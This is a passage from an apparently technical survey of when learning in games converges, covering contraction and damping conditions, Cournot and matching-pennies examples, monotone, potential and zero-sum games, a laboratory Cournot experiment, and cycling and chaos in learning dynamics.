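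Players in that paper maximise their long-run average payoff, so no discount factor shrinks the errors. Adding 1 to every estimated future value adds 1 to every updated value. Such an error does not affect the choice of action, so the paper measures the distance between two sets of values by the span, which is the largest difference between them minus the smallest. The span can shrink without discounting if different starting points lead to similar futures. For example, if every action in every state leads to one particular state with probability at least 0.2, each update reduces the span to at most 0.8 times its previous size.

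### Students who respond to an admission cutoff

The noise that produces a contraction can come from the environment instead of from random choice. *Policy Learning with Competing Agents* (Sahoo and Wager, 2022) studies a college that admits a fixed share of its applicants, those with the highest scores. Each year's applicants see last year's cutoff $r$ and choose how much effort to make. Their effort determines the new score distribution and therefore the new cutoff, so a fixed point is a cutoff that leads to the same cutoff the next year.

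In one dimension, a student whose score would naturally be $z$ chooses an expected score $x$ at a cost of $\frac c2(x-z)^2$. The actual score adds normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and admission is worth 1. The student therefore raises $x$ until the marginal cost equals the marginal gain in the probability of admission,

$$c\,(x-z) = \varphi_\sigma(r-x),$$

where $\varphi_\sigma$ is the density of the noise. Differentiating with respect to $r$ gives the slope of the response,

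$$\frac{dx}{dr} = \frac{\varphi_\sigma'(r-x)}{c + \varphi_\sigma'(r-x)}.$$

The slope of a normal density is never larger in absolute value than $1/(\sigma^2\sqrt{2\pi e})$, or about $0.242/\sigma^2$. This gives two thresholds:

- If $\sigma^2 > 0.242/c$, the denominator is always positive. Each student then has a unique best response that changes smoothly with the cutoff.
- If $\sigma^2 > 0.484/c$, the slope also stays strictly between $-1$ and 1, so the response is a contraction.

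Sahoo and Wager prove that the same thresholds hold for students with several grades or test scores and more general costs, where $c$ is the smallest curvature of any student's cost. The slope of the college's new cutoff with respect to the old one is a weighted average of the students' slopes. Above the first threshold, this average is therefore always less than 1, which guarantees a unique equilibrium. It is also guaranteed to stay greater than $-1$ only above the second threshold.

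Negative slopes come from students who give up. When the cutoff is already above a student's expected score, raising it further reduces the benefit of effort. Without noise, as the cutoff rises, a student makes just enough effort to reach it until the effort outweighs the value of admission, and then abruptly makes none. An equilibrium may not exist in that case.

In one of Sahoo and Wager's examples, $z = 3$ and $c = 0.2$, so the thresholds for $\sigma^2$ are 1.21 and 2.42. Suppose all applicants are like this student and the college admits the top 16%, which puts the equilibrium cutoff one standard deviation above the expected score. With $\sigma^2 = 1.6$, between the two thresholds, the equilibrium cutoff is 5.22, but the slope there is about $-3.1$. The cutoff eventually alternates between roughly 4.4 and 5.8. After a lenient year, students work towards an expected score of about 4.6,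 which raises the cutoff. After a strict year, many give up, and the expected score falls to about 3.2.

At this admission rate, the slope at equilibrium reaches $-1$ exactly at $\sigma^2 = 2.42$, so no lower threshold would guarantee a contraction for all admission rates. If the college is less selective and admits at least half of these identical applicants, the slope at equilibrium lies between 0 and 1 even at $\sigma^2 = 1.6$, and a cutoff that starts near equilibrium converges.

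When only $n$ new applicants arrive each year, chance also moves the cutoff, and the sampling errors accumulate as they do in batch learning. Sahoo and Wager show that if the modulus is $\kappa$ and each year's sampling error is at most $\lambda(1-\kappa)/2$, the cutoff is within $\lambda$ of the equilibrium after enough years. The probability that the error exceeds this limit in a given year falls exponentially with $n$. The cutoff after $t$ years therefore converges in probability to the equilibrium as $n$ grows, as long as $t$ grows more slowly than exponentially in $n$.

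## Games where learning converges although the test fails

Learning can converge even when the operator fails the contraction test. Four Cournot firms that all switch to their best responses at once never settle, but they do if each moves only halfway to its best response. The operator is the same in both cases, but learning in small steps converges under a weaker condition on the operator than full replacement does.

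### What small steps require

Let $\lambda$ be an eigenvalue of the Jacobian $J$ at the fixed point. Full replacement multiplies a small deviation in the corresponding direction by $\lambda$ every round, so all eigenvalues must lie inside the unit circle, where $|\lambda| < 1$. Damped iteration multiplies the deviation by $1 - \alpha + \alpha\lambda$ instead. If $\lambda = a + bi$, the squared size of this factor is

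$$1 - 2\alpha(1-a) + \alpha^2\big((1-a)^2 + b^2\big).$$

When $\alpha$ is small, the last term hardly matters, so the deviation shrinks whenever $a < 1$. The exact limit is

$$\alpha < \frac{2(1-a)}{(1-a)^2 + b^2}.$$

The mean dynamics $dx/dt = F(x) - x$ also require only that every eigenvalue has a real part below 1. Small steps can therefore prevent overshooting caused by a large negative eigenvalue and circling caused by a large imaginary part. They cannot help if a real part is above 1, because the players then move away from the fixed point however small the steps are.

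Damping works in the four-firm Cournot game because the eigenvalues are $1/2$ and $-3/2$. In the restaurant game at $\beta = 3$, the slope at the even split is $-1.5$, so damped learning converges to it from nearby if $\alpha < 0.8$.

Eigenvalues at the fixed point give only local convergence. *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning* (Davydov and Bullo, 2024) describes one-sided tests that give global convergence. In the Euclidean norm, the test passes if, for some $c < 1$, the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part $(J + J^{\top})/2$ is at most $c$ at every point. Only the symmetric part matters because the rate of change of the squared distance between two solutions depends on $w^{\top}Jw$, where $w$ is their difference, and the rest of $J$ contributes nothing to it. If the test passes on a convex set, the distance between any two solutions of the mean dynamics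 shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-(1-c)t}$.

Sufficiently small damped steps are then Euclidean contractions too. If $K$ bounds how quickly $F(x) - x$ changes, their modulus is at most

$$\sqrt{1 - 2\alpha(1-c) + \alpha^2K^2}.$$

The calculation is the same as for gradient play in strongly monotone games, with $F(x) - x$ in place of the payoff gradients. The mean-square bounds for noisy learning therefore still apply, even if $F$ is not a contraction.

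The one-sided test in the sup norm is

$$J_{ii} + \sum_{j \ne i}|J_{ij}| \le c < 1 \quad \text{for every row } i.$$

The small-step test differs from the row-sum test only in keeping the sign of $J_{ii}$. A player's best response does not depend on the player's own current strategy, so $J_{ii} = 0$ and the two tests coincide. To show that small steps help best-response learning converge, we need another norm or another argument.

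### Matching pennies with logit players

In matching pennies, suppose the winner gets 1 and the loser 0. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the players' probabilities of heads minus their probabilities of tails. Player 1 wants to match and player 2 wants to differ, so the logit operator is

$$F(d_1, d_2) = \big(\tanh(\beta d_2/2),\; -\tanh(\beta d_1/2)\big).$$

At the even mixture, the Jacobian's eigenvalues are $\pm i\beta/2$. Full replacement is a contraction for $\beta < 2$. For $\beta > 2$, almost every starting point leads to a four-round cycle. At $\beta = 4$, each player chooses heads with probability 0.98 for two rounds and 0.02 for the next two.

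The real parts of the eigenvalues are zero, so the mean dynamics are stable at every $\beta$. With a constant step, the players converge from nearby if

$$\alpha < \frac{8}{4 + \beta^2}.$$

This limit is 0.4 at $\beta = 4$ and 0.08 at $\beta = 10$, so players who react more sharply must take smaller steps.

The one-sided Euclidean test passes only up to about $\beta = 4.2$. The two influences cancel exactly at the even mixture, but elsewhere one slope can be much steeper than the other. The mean dynamics still converge from every starting point at higher $\beta$. To prove it, let $G(d) = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\cosh(\beta d/2)$, whose derivative is $\tanh(\beta d/2)$. Along any solution,

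$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(G(d_1) + G(d_2)\big) = -d_1\tanh(\beta d_1/2) - d_2\tanh(\beta d_2/2).$$

The products of the two players' responses cancel because the players' incentives are opposed. The right-hand side is negative except at the even mixture, so the sum decreases along every solution until the players reach that mixture. This makes the sum a Lyapunov function. The differential-equation method shows that learning from unbiased noisy observations of $F$ with shrinking steps also converges to the even mixture.

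Davydov and Bullo note that a system with an exponentially stable equilibrium is a contraction in some metric that varies from point to point, at least among the starting points that lead to the equilibrium. That metric may be hard to find, so a Lyapunov function is often more practical.

Purely imaginary eigenvalues also occur when strategies are continuous. *Learning in Markets* (2021) analyses a contest in which two firms choose effort levels and one is $r$ times as able as the other. The best-response eigenvalues at equilibrium have size $|r-1|/(2\sqrt r)$, which exceeds 1 once $r$ is above 5.83. Full replacement is then unstable, but the equilibrium is locally stable if both firms move only a fraction $\alpha < 8r/(r+1)^2$ of the way to their best responses each round. When $r = 10$, this limit is about two thirds.

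### Monotone games

A game is strictly monotone if

$$(v(x) - v(y))\cdot(x-y) < 0 \quad \text{for all } x \ne y,$$

where $v$ stacks the players' payoff gradients. J. B. Rosen proved in 1965 that, with concave payoffs and a compact convex strategy set, such a game has a unique equilibrium, and players who continuously follow their payoff gradients reach it from every starting point. Strong monotonicity adds a uniform margin $m$, which makes small gradient steps a contraction. Without this margin there may be no contraction and no geometric rate. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that noisy learning still converges in strictly monotone games.

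The inequality must be strict to guarantee convergence. In a two-player game with payoffs $x_1x_2$ and $-x_1x_2$, the left-hand side is always zero, yet the players move away from equilibrium because each gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies their distance from it by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$.

Rosen's condition also allows each player's gradient to be multiplied by a positive weight. Suppose the gradients are $-x_1 + 4x_2$ and $-x_2 - x_1/4$. The unweighted condition fails, but if the second player's gradient gets 16 times the weight of the first's, the cross terms cancel and the condition holds. Small gradient steps therefore converge, but play does not converge if both players switch fully to their best responses each round, because $(x_1, x_2)$ becomes $(-x_1, -x_2)$ every two rounds. *Small-Gain Nash* (2025) treats the weighted condition as a contraction condition with a metric that is the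 same at every point. *Interbank Lending Games* (2026) verifies Rosen's condition with equal weights for banks that lend to one another, and concludes that gradient play with suitable steps reaches the unique equilibrium.

*Convergence of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics in Contractive Games* (2026) uses "contractive" to mean that payoffs are monotone, not that an operator shrinks distances. Several learning rules in the paper converge to the unique Nash equilibrium in strictly contractive games. Another converges exponentially fast, but to a perturbed equilibrium.

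Parise and Ozdaglar (2017), in *A variational inequality framework for network games*, show how monotonicity and contraction come apart for best responses. In their example, each of four players has the best response

$$\max\Big(0,\; 1 - \tfrac12\sum_{j \ne i} x_j\Big).$$

This game is the four-firm Cournot game with output measured in different units. It is strongly monotone with $m = 1/2$, but the row sum of the best response is $3/2$ and simultaneous updates do not converge.

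In a second version, player 1 reacts positively to the others, with slope $3/2$. The game remains strongly monotone with the same margin. Full replacement has two eigenvalues near $-0.5 \pm 1.41i$, each of size 1.5, so deviations spiral outwards. In Parise and Ozdaglar's simulation, players who take turns also fail to converge. However, the real parts are below 1, and damped simultaneous updates converge from points near the equilibrium if $\alpha$ is below about 0.7.

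In continuous time, best-response dynamics converge from every starting point in both versions. Parise and Ozdaglar prove this for strongly monotone games in which each player's cost is quadratic in the player's own strategy. Their Lyapunov function adds up how much each player could reduce their cost by switching alone to a best response. This total falls towards zero as the players move gradually. The total can rise if they all jump to their best responses at once, because each player's move changes the others' best responses.

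### Cournot games that are not monotone

Linear Cournot competition is strongly monotone if the price formula $1 - \sum_j x_j$ can go below zero. If the price more realistically stops at zero, the game may not be monotone. *No-regret Learning in Cournot Games* gives an example with four firms and a marginal cost of 0.05. It compares two profiles, one with a total output of 0.85 and one with a total output of 1.17, where the price is zero. The monotonicity product for these profiles is $+0.0242$, but in a monotone game it is never positive.

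The sign changes because extra output cannot lower a price that is already zero. A firm that produces 0.2 when total output is 0.85 gains about 0.1 per unit by cutting back slightly, because the price rises. When total output is high enough to push the price to zero, a small cut saves only the production cost of 0.05 per unit, so the incentive to cut is weaker even though total output is higher.

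The equilibrium is nevertheless unique, and the paper proves that play converges to it in measure when firms use no-regret algorithms. Such an algorithm's average payoff eventually matches or exceeds that of the best fixed action in hindsight. Convergence in measure allows firms to deviate from equilibrium as long as the share of rounds in which they do so goes to zero. The convergence rate in the number of rounds $T$ is $T^{-1/2}$ for algorithms that use payoff gradients and $T^{-1/4}$ for those that use only realised payoffs.

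### Potential games

In a potential game, a single function $\Phi$ changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. The linear Cournot game has the potential

$$\Phi(x) = \sum_i x_i - \sum_i x_i^2 - \sum_{i<j} x_ix_j.$$

When firms take turns playing best responses, no move lowers $\Phi$. Since $\Phi$ is strongly concave, play converges to its only maximum, the equilibrium. When firms move simultaneously, $\Phi$ can fall. For example, with four firms, $\Phi$ is 0.4 at equilibrium. If all four start from zero and switch to 1/2, $\Phi$ falls from 0 to $-0.5$, although each firm would have raised it by moving alone.

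Parise and Ozdaglar compare the guarantees for best responses under three conditions:

| How players update | Strongly concave potential | Strongly monotone | Weighted contraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuously | Converges | Converges if own costs are quadratic | Converges |
| In turns | Converges | May fail | Converges |
| All at once | May fail | May fail | Converges |

A potential does not have to be concave. The matching game has a potential and up to three logit equilibria, so no contraction is possible at high $\beta$. Gradual learning still converges to one of these equilibria, and which one depends on the starting point or chance.

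*On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play* (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2002) proves convergence for potential games and several other classes. In fictitious play, each player responds to the average of the opponents' past actions. The stochastic version adds random shocks to payoffs before each choice. In round $t$, average play moves about $1/t$ of the way to the latest actions, so the process is a stochastic approximation with mean dynamics $F(x) - x$. If the shocks have a Gumbel distribution, $F$ is the logit operator.

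Hofbauer and Sandholm also show that, for other shock distributions, a player with random payoff shocks behaves like one who maximises expected payoff minus a penalty, whenever the choice probabilities are smooth. The penalty is a fixed function of the chosen probabilities. For logit choice, it is the negative of the entropy term. The total payoff with the penalties included then yields Lyapunov functions for potential games, zero-sum games and games with an interior evolutionarily stable strategy, which is a mixed strategy that uses every action and resists invasion by a small group playing anything else.

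A different argument applies to supermodular games, in which a higher action by one player makes higher actions more attractive to the others. The players' influences on each other are then all reinforcing, and almost every solution of the mean dynamics converges to a rest point. Dumett and Cominetti's proof for two drivers used the same idea.

### Zero-sum games at every temperature

The Lyapunov argument for matching pennies extends to all two-player zero-sum games with logit choice. The Lyapunov function is the sum of what each player could gain by switching strategy alone, including the entropy terms. The interaction terms cancel because one player's payoff is minus the other's, and the strict concavity of entropy makes the sum fall over time. Hofbauer and Sandholm's theorem therefore requires no upper limit on $\beta$.

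*Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) proves that a continuous-time model of Q-learning converges to a quantal response equilibrium in network games whose weighted payoffs sum to zero. Every player must explore at a positive rate, since a player who does not may end up at a boundary point. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (2024) derives exploration rates that are sufficient for convergence in any network game. If each pair of neighbours plays a zero-sum game, any positive rate is enough.

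Zero-sum network games may have many Nash equilibria, but their quantal response equilibrium is unique at every positive temperature $1/\beta$. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games*, a September 2026 paper, uses this uniqueness to find approximate Nash equilibria in games with changing states and a fixed number of rounds $H$. The players update their policies with an entropy bonus, and the final policies are within $\varepsilon$ of equilibrium after a number of updates of order

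$$\frac{N^2H^3\log A}{\varepsilon},$$

up to logarithmic factors, for $N$ players with at most $A$ actions each. The temperature falls in proportion to $\varepsilon$.

The method avoids the usual conflict between contraction and closeness to Nash equilibrium, but it requires players to know the game and see one another's policies.

### A continuum of equilibria

Learning can converge even when the equilibria form a line. Suppose player 1's payoff is $-x_1^2/2 - x_1x_2$ and player 2's is $-x_2^2/2 - x_1x_2$. Each player's payoff gradient is $-(x_1+x_2)$, so every profile with $x_1 + x_2 = 0$ is an equilibrium. Small gradient steps shrink the sum $x_1 + x_2$ and leave the difference $x_1 - x_2$ unchanged, so players who start at $(1, 0)$ approach $(0.5, -0.5)$. If both players instead switch fully to their best responses at once, they alternate between $(1, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$.

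Chandak, Tamizholi and Bambos (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Learning in Co-coercive Games*, study a class that includes this example. A game is co-coercive if, for some $\lambda > 0$,

$$(v(x)-v(y))\cdot(x-y) \le -\lambda\,\|v(x)-v(y)\|^2.$$

The payoff gradients must pull two profiles together whenever the gradients at those profiles differ, but different profiles may have the same gradients. A gradient step of size at most $2\lambda$ then never increases the Euclidean distance between profiles, though it may leave some distances unchanged. The class includes potential games with a smooth concave potential. It excludes the game with payoffs $x_1x_2$ and $-x_1x_2$, where the gradients differ between profiles but do not pull them together.

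Chandak and colleagues prove that noisy gradient play converges almost surely to the set of equilibria, if that set is not empty. They measure the remaining error by the expected squared size of the payoff gradients, which is zero at equilibrium. With steps of order $t^{-2/3}$, their bound is of order

$$\frac{\log t}{t^{1/3}}.$$

In strongly monotone games, the mean-square distance from equilibrium can fall like $1/t$. At that rate, a thousandfold reduction takes about a thousand times as many rounds, while the bound for co-coercive games requires more than a billion times as many. Earlier guarantees for the final strategies in co-coercive games assumed that the noise disappears near equilibrium. Chandak and colleagues allow noise that persists there and grows with the size of the strategies.

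### Splitting the operator

If no convergence theorem applies, it may still be possible to bound where learning ends up. Arefizadeh, Etesami and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Dynamics in Games*, approximate the operator $F$ by a contraction $C$ with modulus $L$. Suppose the two differ by at most $\delta$ throughout the region where play ends up. Then the iterates of $F$ eventually stay within

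$$\frac{\delta}{1-L}$$

of the fixed point of $C$, up to an arbitrarily small margin. The proof treats the difference $F(x) - C(x)$ as an error in each update, and these errors add up in the same way as sampling errors in batch learning. If a change in payoffs moves the operator by up to another $\delta_1$, the bound becomes $(\delta+\delta_1)/(1-L)$.

For example, full replacement in the restaurant game at $\beta = 2.2$ turns a difference $d$ into $-\tanh(1.1d)$, which is not a contraction. The map $C(d) = -0.82d$ is a contraction, and the two maps differ by at most 0.091. The bound on $|d|$ is therefore about 0.50, so each restaurant's share eventually stays between about 25% and 75%. The shares in fact alternate between these two values, so the bound is essentially exact.

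Arefizadeh and colleagues note that some contraction $C$ always exists, but it may be a poor approximation. For example, a constant map has $L = 0$, but $\delta$ may then be as large as the strategy set, which makes the bound uninformative.

One can also compare the game itself with a better-behaved one. Arefizadeh and colleagues show that if players improve their payoffs one at a time in a finite game close to a potential game, they reach an equilibrium or a cycle of approximate equilibria. The possible error is proportional to the number of action profiles, which is 1,024 for ten players with two actions each. *Beyond Strict Competition* (2023) shows that in network games that are almost zero-sum, Q-learning ends up in a region around a unique quantal response equilibrium, and the region shrinks as the game gets closer to zero-sum.

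### Four-firm Cournot markets in the laboratory

In *Stability of the Cournot Process* (2002), Huck, Normann and Oechssler tested whether people reproduce the instability that Theocharis predicted. They recruited 48 participants at Humboldt University in Berlin in 1997 and divided them into 12 markets of four firms. Each market ran for 40 rounds with price $100 - Q$, where $Q$ is total output, and a production cost of 1 per unit. In equilibrium, each firm produces 19.8 and total output is 79.2.

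The participants knew demand and costs, and saw their rivals' total output after each round. A profit calculator could show them the best response to any total they entered, which made the best-response process easy to follow. On average, they used the calculator in two out of three rounds.

In six markets, all firms could change their output every round. Under pure best response, each firm's output should eventually alternate between 0 and 49.5. In the other six markets, each firm had to keep its previous output with probability 1/3 each round. Huck and colleagues had proved earlier that this inertia makes best-response play converge.

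The predicted difference did not appear:

| | Free adjustment | Inertia |
|---|---|---|
| Average total output, last 20 rounds | 84.0 | 82.6 |
| Standard deviation of total output, first half | 13.6 | 16.4 |
| Standard deviation of total output, second half | 8.2 | 10.0 |

Both groups of markets produced slightly more than the equilibrium output, and their fluctuations shrank. In both groups, the most common individual choices were near the equilibrium quantity.

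Participants rarely behaved as the best-response model assumes. With free adjustment, they moved exactly to the best response in only 5% of cases. In 52% they moved in the right direction but less than 80% of the way, and in 22% they moved away from it. Partial adjustment can explain the stability, but not the moves away from the best response.

Fictitious play also predicts convergence and fits the overall pattern of total output quite well, but it predicts individual decisions poorly. About half of the changes in output went in the opposite direction to its prediction.

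The regressions by Huck and colleagues favour a mixture of best response and imitation of the other firms' average output. With free adjustment, the estimated weights are 0.43 on best response and 0.32 on imitation. If all firms imitate the average of the others, total output does not change. If all play best responses, its deviation from equilibrium is multiplied by $-3/2$. A mixture with weight $\alpha$ on best response therefore multiplies the deviation by

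$$(1-\alpha) - \tfrac32\alpha = 1 - \tfrac52\alpha,$$

which gives convergence when $\alpha < 4/5$. This is also the damping limit $4/(n+1)$ for four firms, because imitating the average has the same effect on total output as standing still. Rescaled to sum to 1, the estimated weights give $\alpha \approx 0.57$, well below the limit. In simulations with this value, output came within 1% of equilibrium after 6.5 rounds on average.

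Huck and colleagues contrast their result with a 1998 duopoly experiment by Cox and Walker, in which play converged to the stable equilibrium but was almost never near the unstable one. Huck and colleagues call for more experiments to explain the difference, but the eigenvalues may explain it. With four identical firms, the unstable eigenvalue is $-3/2$, and sufficiently cautious adjustment removes the instability. In a duopoly with downward-sloping best responses, the eigenvalues are plus and minus the square root of the product of the slopes. If this product exceeds 1, one eigenvalue is above $+1$, so adjusting more cautiously cannot stabilise the equilibrium.

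## Games where learning does not converge

Small steps cannot stabilise an equilibrium at which the operator has an eigenvalue with a real part above 1. This can happen even when the game has only one equilibrium. The standard example is a three-player version of matching pennies that James Jordan published in 1993.

### Three-player matching pennies

Each player chooses heads or tails. Player 1 wins by matching player 2, player 2 wins by matching player 3, and player 3 wins by differing from player 1. A win pays 1 and a loss pays 0. Let $d_i$ be player $i$'s probability of heads minus the probability of tails. The logit operator is

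$$F(d) = \big(\tanh(\beta d_2/2),\; \tanh(\beta d_3/2),\; -\tanh(\beta d_1/2)\big).$$

At a fixed point, $d_1$ depends on $d_2$, which depends on $d_3$, which depends on $d_1$. Substituting around this loop makes $d_1$ equal to a decreasing function of itself, so there is only one solution. In that solution, all three players choose each action with equal probability, whatever $\beta$ is.

The Jacobian there is

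$$J = \frac{\beta}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Applying $J$ three times returns every deviation to its original coordinate, with its sign reversed and its size multiplied by $(\beta/2)^3$. Each eigenvalue therefore satisfies $\lambda^3 = -(\beta/2)^3$, and the three solutions are

$$-\frac{\beta}{2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\beta}{4}\big(1 \pm i\sqrt3\big).$$

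Every row of the Jacobian has a single nonzero entry, which never exceeds $\beta/2$ in size, so $F$ is a sup-norm contraction for $\beta < 2$. The mean dynamics stay locally stable as long as the largest real part, $\beta/4$, is below 1. This gives three ranges:

| $\beta$ | Full replacement | Sufficiently small steps |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Converges | Converge |
| 2 to 4 | Cycles | Converge |
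| Above 4 | Cycles | Cycle |

At $\beta = 3$, full replacement leads from almost every starting point to a cycle of two or six rounds, in which each player chooses heads with probability 0.93 or 0.07. Damped learning converges from starting points near the equilibrium if the players move less than 0.29 of the way to their new strategies each round. At $\beta = 3.9$, this limit is about 0.018.

At $\beta = 5$, a small deviation roughly doubles each time play circles the equilibrium. Smaller steps slow the circling and the growth equally, so they do not make play converge. Only deviations of the form $(s, -s, s)$ shrink, and any noise adds other deviations.

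Benaïm and Hirsch (1999), in *Mixed Equilibria and Dynamical Systems Arising from Fictitious Play in Perturbed Games*, proved conditions under which stochastic fictitious play converges or fails to converge in this game. The conditions depend on the density of the difference between the random payoff shocks to a player's two actions, which they assume is smooth and strictly positive. Learning converges almost surely if this density is below 1/2 everywhere in the relevant range. It almost surely does not converge to the equilibrium if the geometric mean of the three players' densities at zero is above 1/2. In that case, if the noise is analytic, as in logit choice, play approaches one of a finite number of periodic orbits.

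Benaïm and Hirsch use payoffs of 1 and $-1$. After conversion to payoffs of 1 and 0, the density for logit choice peaks at $\beta/8$, so identical logit players converge below $\beta = 4$ and cycle above it. For $\beta$ between 2 and 4, their theorem therefore establishes global convergence where the contraction test fails. The one-sided Euclidean test of the previous section covers this range only up to about 2.8. *On Passivity, Reinforcement Learning and Higher-Order Learning in Multi-Agent Finite Games* (2018) uses an energy argument that guarantees convergence only up to the equivalent of $\beta = 2$, the same limit as the contraction test.

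The proof depends on the signs of the influences. If we swap the names of player 2's actions, every influence becomes negative. A theorem about such systems shows that the long-run behaviour lies on a two-dimensional surface, where paths cannot cross and chaos is impossible, so only equilibria and cycles remain. When the density is below 1/2, any cycle at the edge of the region where paths lead to the equilibrium would have to attract all nearby points. But points just inside the edge go to the equilibrium, so no such cycle exists.

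If player 3 also wanted to match, the influences would reinforce one another. The even mixture would still lose stability, now at $\beta = 2$, but Benaïm and Hirsch prove that learning in this case almost surely reaches some equilibrium. For small constant steps, *Stochastic Approximation Algorithms with Constant Step Size Whose Average Is Cooperative* (Benaïm and Hirsch, 1999) shows that processes with reinforcing influences spend most of their time near stable equilibria.

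Mukherji, McCabe and Runkle (2000) had people play three-person matching pennies with full information about payoffs, and could not reject the hypothesis that the participants played the mixed equilibrium. This is compatible with the theory, because the participants may have responded too weakly to payoff differences for the equilibrium to be unstable.

### Shapley's game

In 1964 Lloyd Shapley gave a two-player example in which ordinary fictitious play, without random shocks, does not converge. Player 1 wants to match player 2, while player 2 wants to be one action ahead of player 1, with action 1 following action 3:

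| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **2** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **3** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose all three actions with equal probability. If both start with action 1, player 2 soon switches to action 2, player 1 follows, player 2 moves on to action 3, and so on through six profiles. Each player responds to the other's whole history, so a new action must be repeated often enough to outweigh the old ones, and the runs of each profile become longer.

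Suppose that each run is eventually $g$ times as long as the one before. A player switches when the opponent's current action has become as frequent as the previously most frequent one. Adding up the earlier runs of both actions turns this condition into

$$g^3 = g^2 + 1,$$

so $g \approx 1.47$. A full cycle of six runs multiplies the total number of rounds by about ten.

Here the averages do not converge, unlike in two-player zero-sum games, where they converge under fictitious play even when the players keep switching actions. By the time each run ends, it accounts for 32% of all rounds played so far, which is enough to move the averages substantially. The frequency of each action keeps swinging between 13% and 59%.

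Large steps do not cause these swings, because the steps of fictitious play shrink towards zero. Enough randomness can stop the swings. The logit operator's eigenvalues at the equilibrium are $\pm\frac{\beta}{6}(1 \pm i\sqrt3)$, so the mean dynamics are locally stable below $\beta = 6$ and unstable above.

Both players do better in the cycle than at the equilibrium. In every round of the cycle, one player or the other wins, and their average payoffs vary between 0.41 and 0.59. At the equilibrium each gets 1/3, because neither wins in a third of the rounds.

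### Which mixed equilibria survive sharp choice

The instability at high $\beta$ has a general cause. Let $G$ be the Jacobian of the players' payoff gradients at an equilibrium in which everyone uses every action. A player's payoff is linear in that player's own probabilities, so the diagonal blocks of $G$ are zero. The Jacobian of a smoothed best response is $\beta H^{-1}G$, where $H$ contains the curvature of each player's penalty function, such as the negative of entropy. The eigenvalues of $H^{-1}G$ therefore sum to zero, so either they all have real part zero or at least one has a positive real part. In the second case, multiplying by a large enough $\beta$ raises that real part above 1.

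So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, call an equilibrium uniformly stable if all these eigenvalues are purely imaginary for every possible $H$. If an equilibrium is not uniformly stable, they prove that some penalty functions make the nearby smoothed equilibria unstable at every step size once $\beta$ is large. If a unique equilibrium lies in a region where the condition holds throughout, damped learning converges from nearby for every penalty function in their class. In the notation used here, their limit on the step size is

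$$\alpha \le \frac{1}{2(1 + \beta^2W^2)},$$

where $W$ is a constant. Doubling $\beta$ therefore requires steps about a quarter as large. If $\beta$ rises over time, the resulting error relative to the exact Nash equilibrium falls like $T^{-1/2}$ in the number of updates $T$.

So and Ma also show that if an equilibrium lies in a uniformly stable region, the players cannot all gain by moving together to a nearby profile. Equilibria like the one in Shapley's game therefore cannot lie in such a region, because both players gain there if player 1 plays action 1 slightly more and player 2 plays action 3 slightly less. Gains here include only the part of each payoff that the player's own strategy affects, because the rest does not influence learning.

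The converse is false. In Jordan's game, the players' expected gains relative to the equilibrium are proportional to $d_1d_2$, $d_2d_3$ and $-d_3d_1$. These cannot all be positive, so the players cannot all gain together, yet the equilibrium is unstable at high $\beta$.

Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe (2024), in *Nash Equilibrium and Learning Dynamics in Three-Player Matching m-Action Games*, study payoffs that can depend on all three choices at once. If exactly two players choose the same action, one beats the other, in a circular order. Let $a$ be the payoff when all three match minus the payoff from choosing differently from both others, and let $b > 0$ be the winner's payoff minus the loser's. With two actions, the growth rates of small deviations from the even mixture are proportional to

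$$2a \qquad \text{and} \qquad -a \pm i\sqrt3\,b.$$

They sum to zero. When $a$ is positive, the players move away from the even mixture by synchronising their choices. When $a$ is negative, they spiral outwards, staying near each successive profile for longer than the last. When $a$ is zero, they circle the equilibrium without moving closer to it or farther away.

A strict equilibrium is locally stable under many learning rules, but that does not guarantee global convergence. *Agentic Markets* (2025) extends two-player matching pennies to a game with a single strict equilibrium that gradient-based learning fails to reach from some starting points.

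### Chaos from large steps

In a congestion game with two routes, learning converges with small steps and can be chaotic with large ones. Suppose the cost of each route is proportional to its traffic, and let $x$ be the share of drivers on the first. Under the multiplicative-weights rule, each route's share is multiplied by $e^{-\eta \cdot \text{cost}}$ and then rescaled so that the shares sum to one. If $b$ is the equilibrium share of the first route, this gives

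$$x_{t+1} = \frac{x_t}{x_t + (1-x_t)\,e^{a(x_t - b)}}.$$

Here $a$ is the learning rate $\eta$ times total traffic times the sum of the two routes' cost slopes, so more traffic has the same effect as a higher learning rate. The slope of the map at equilibrium is $1 - ab(1-b)$, so the equilibrium is locally stable only if $a < 2/(b(1-b))$.

For $b = 0.3$, this limit is about 9.5. At $a = 5$, a small deviation almost disappears in one round. At $a = 12$, the share can settle into a stable cycle between 54% and 6%. At $a = 20$, a share that starts at 0.012% rises to 4.7%, then to 89%, and falls to 0.006% in the third round.

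This sequence is enough to prove chaos. Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke showed in 1975 that a continuous map of an interval is chaotic if applying it repeatedly to some point raises the value twice in a row and then lowers it to the starting value or below. Chaos here means that, for some uncountable set of starting points, the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close and separate again. These points may still be rare, so the theorem does not show that a typical starting point leads to irregular behaviour.

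The average share over time still converges to the equilibrium. Each round lowers the logarithm of $x/(1-x)$ by $a(x-b)$. This logarithm stays bounded, so the average of $x - b$ must go to zero. But uneven traffic from day to day raises costs. In the cycle at $a = 12$, the average driver's cost is 27% higher than in equilibrium.

In *Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates*, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues (2023) let the drivers adjust their learning rate. The drivers learn quickly when the routes' past costs have been similar and more slowly when one route has been clearly better. The rate depends continuously on the average of $a_t(x_t - b)$ and stays between two positive limits.

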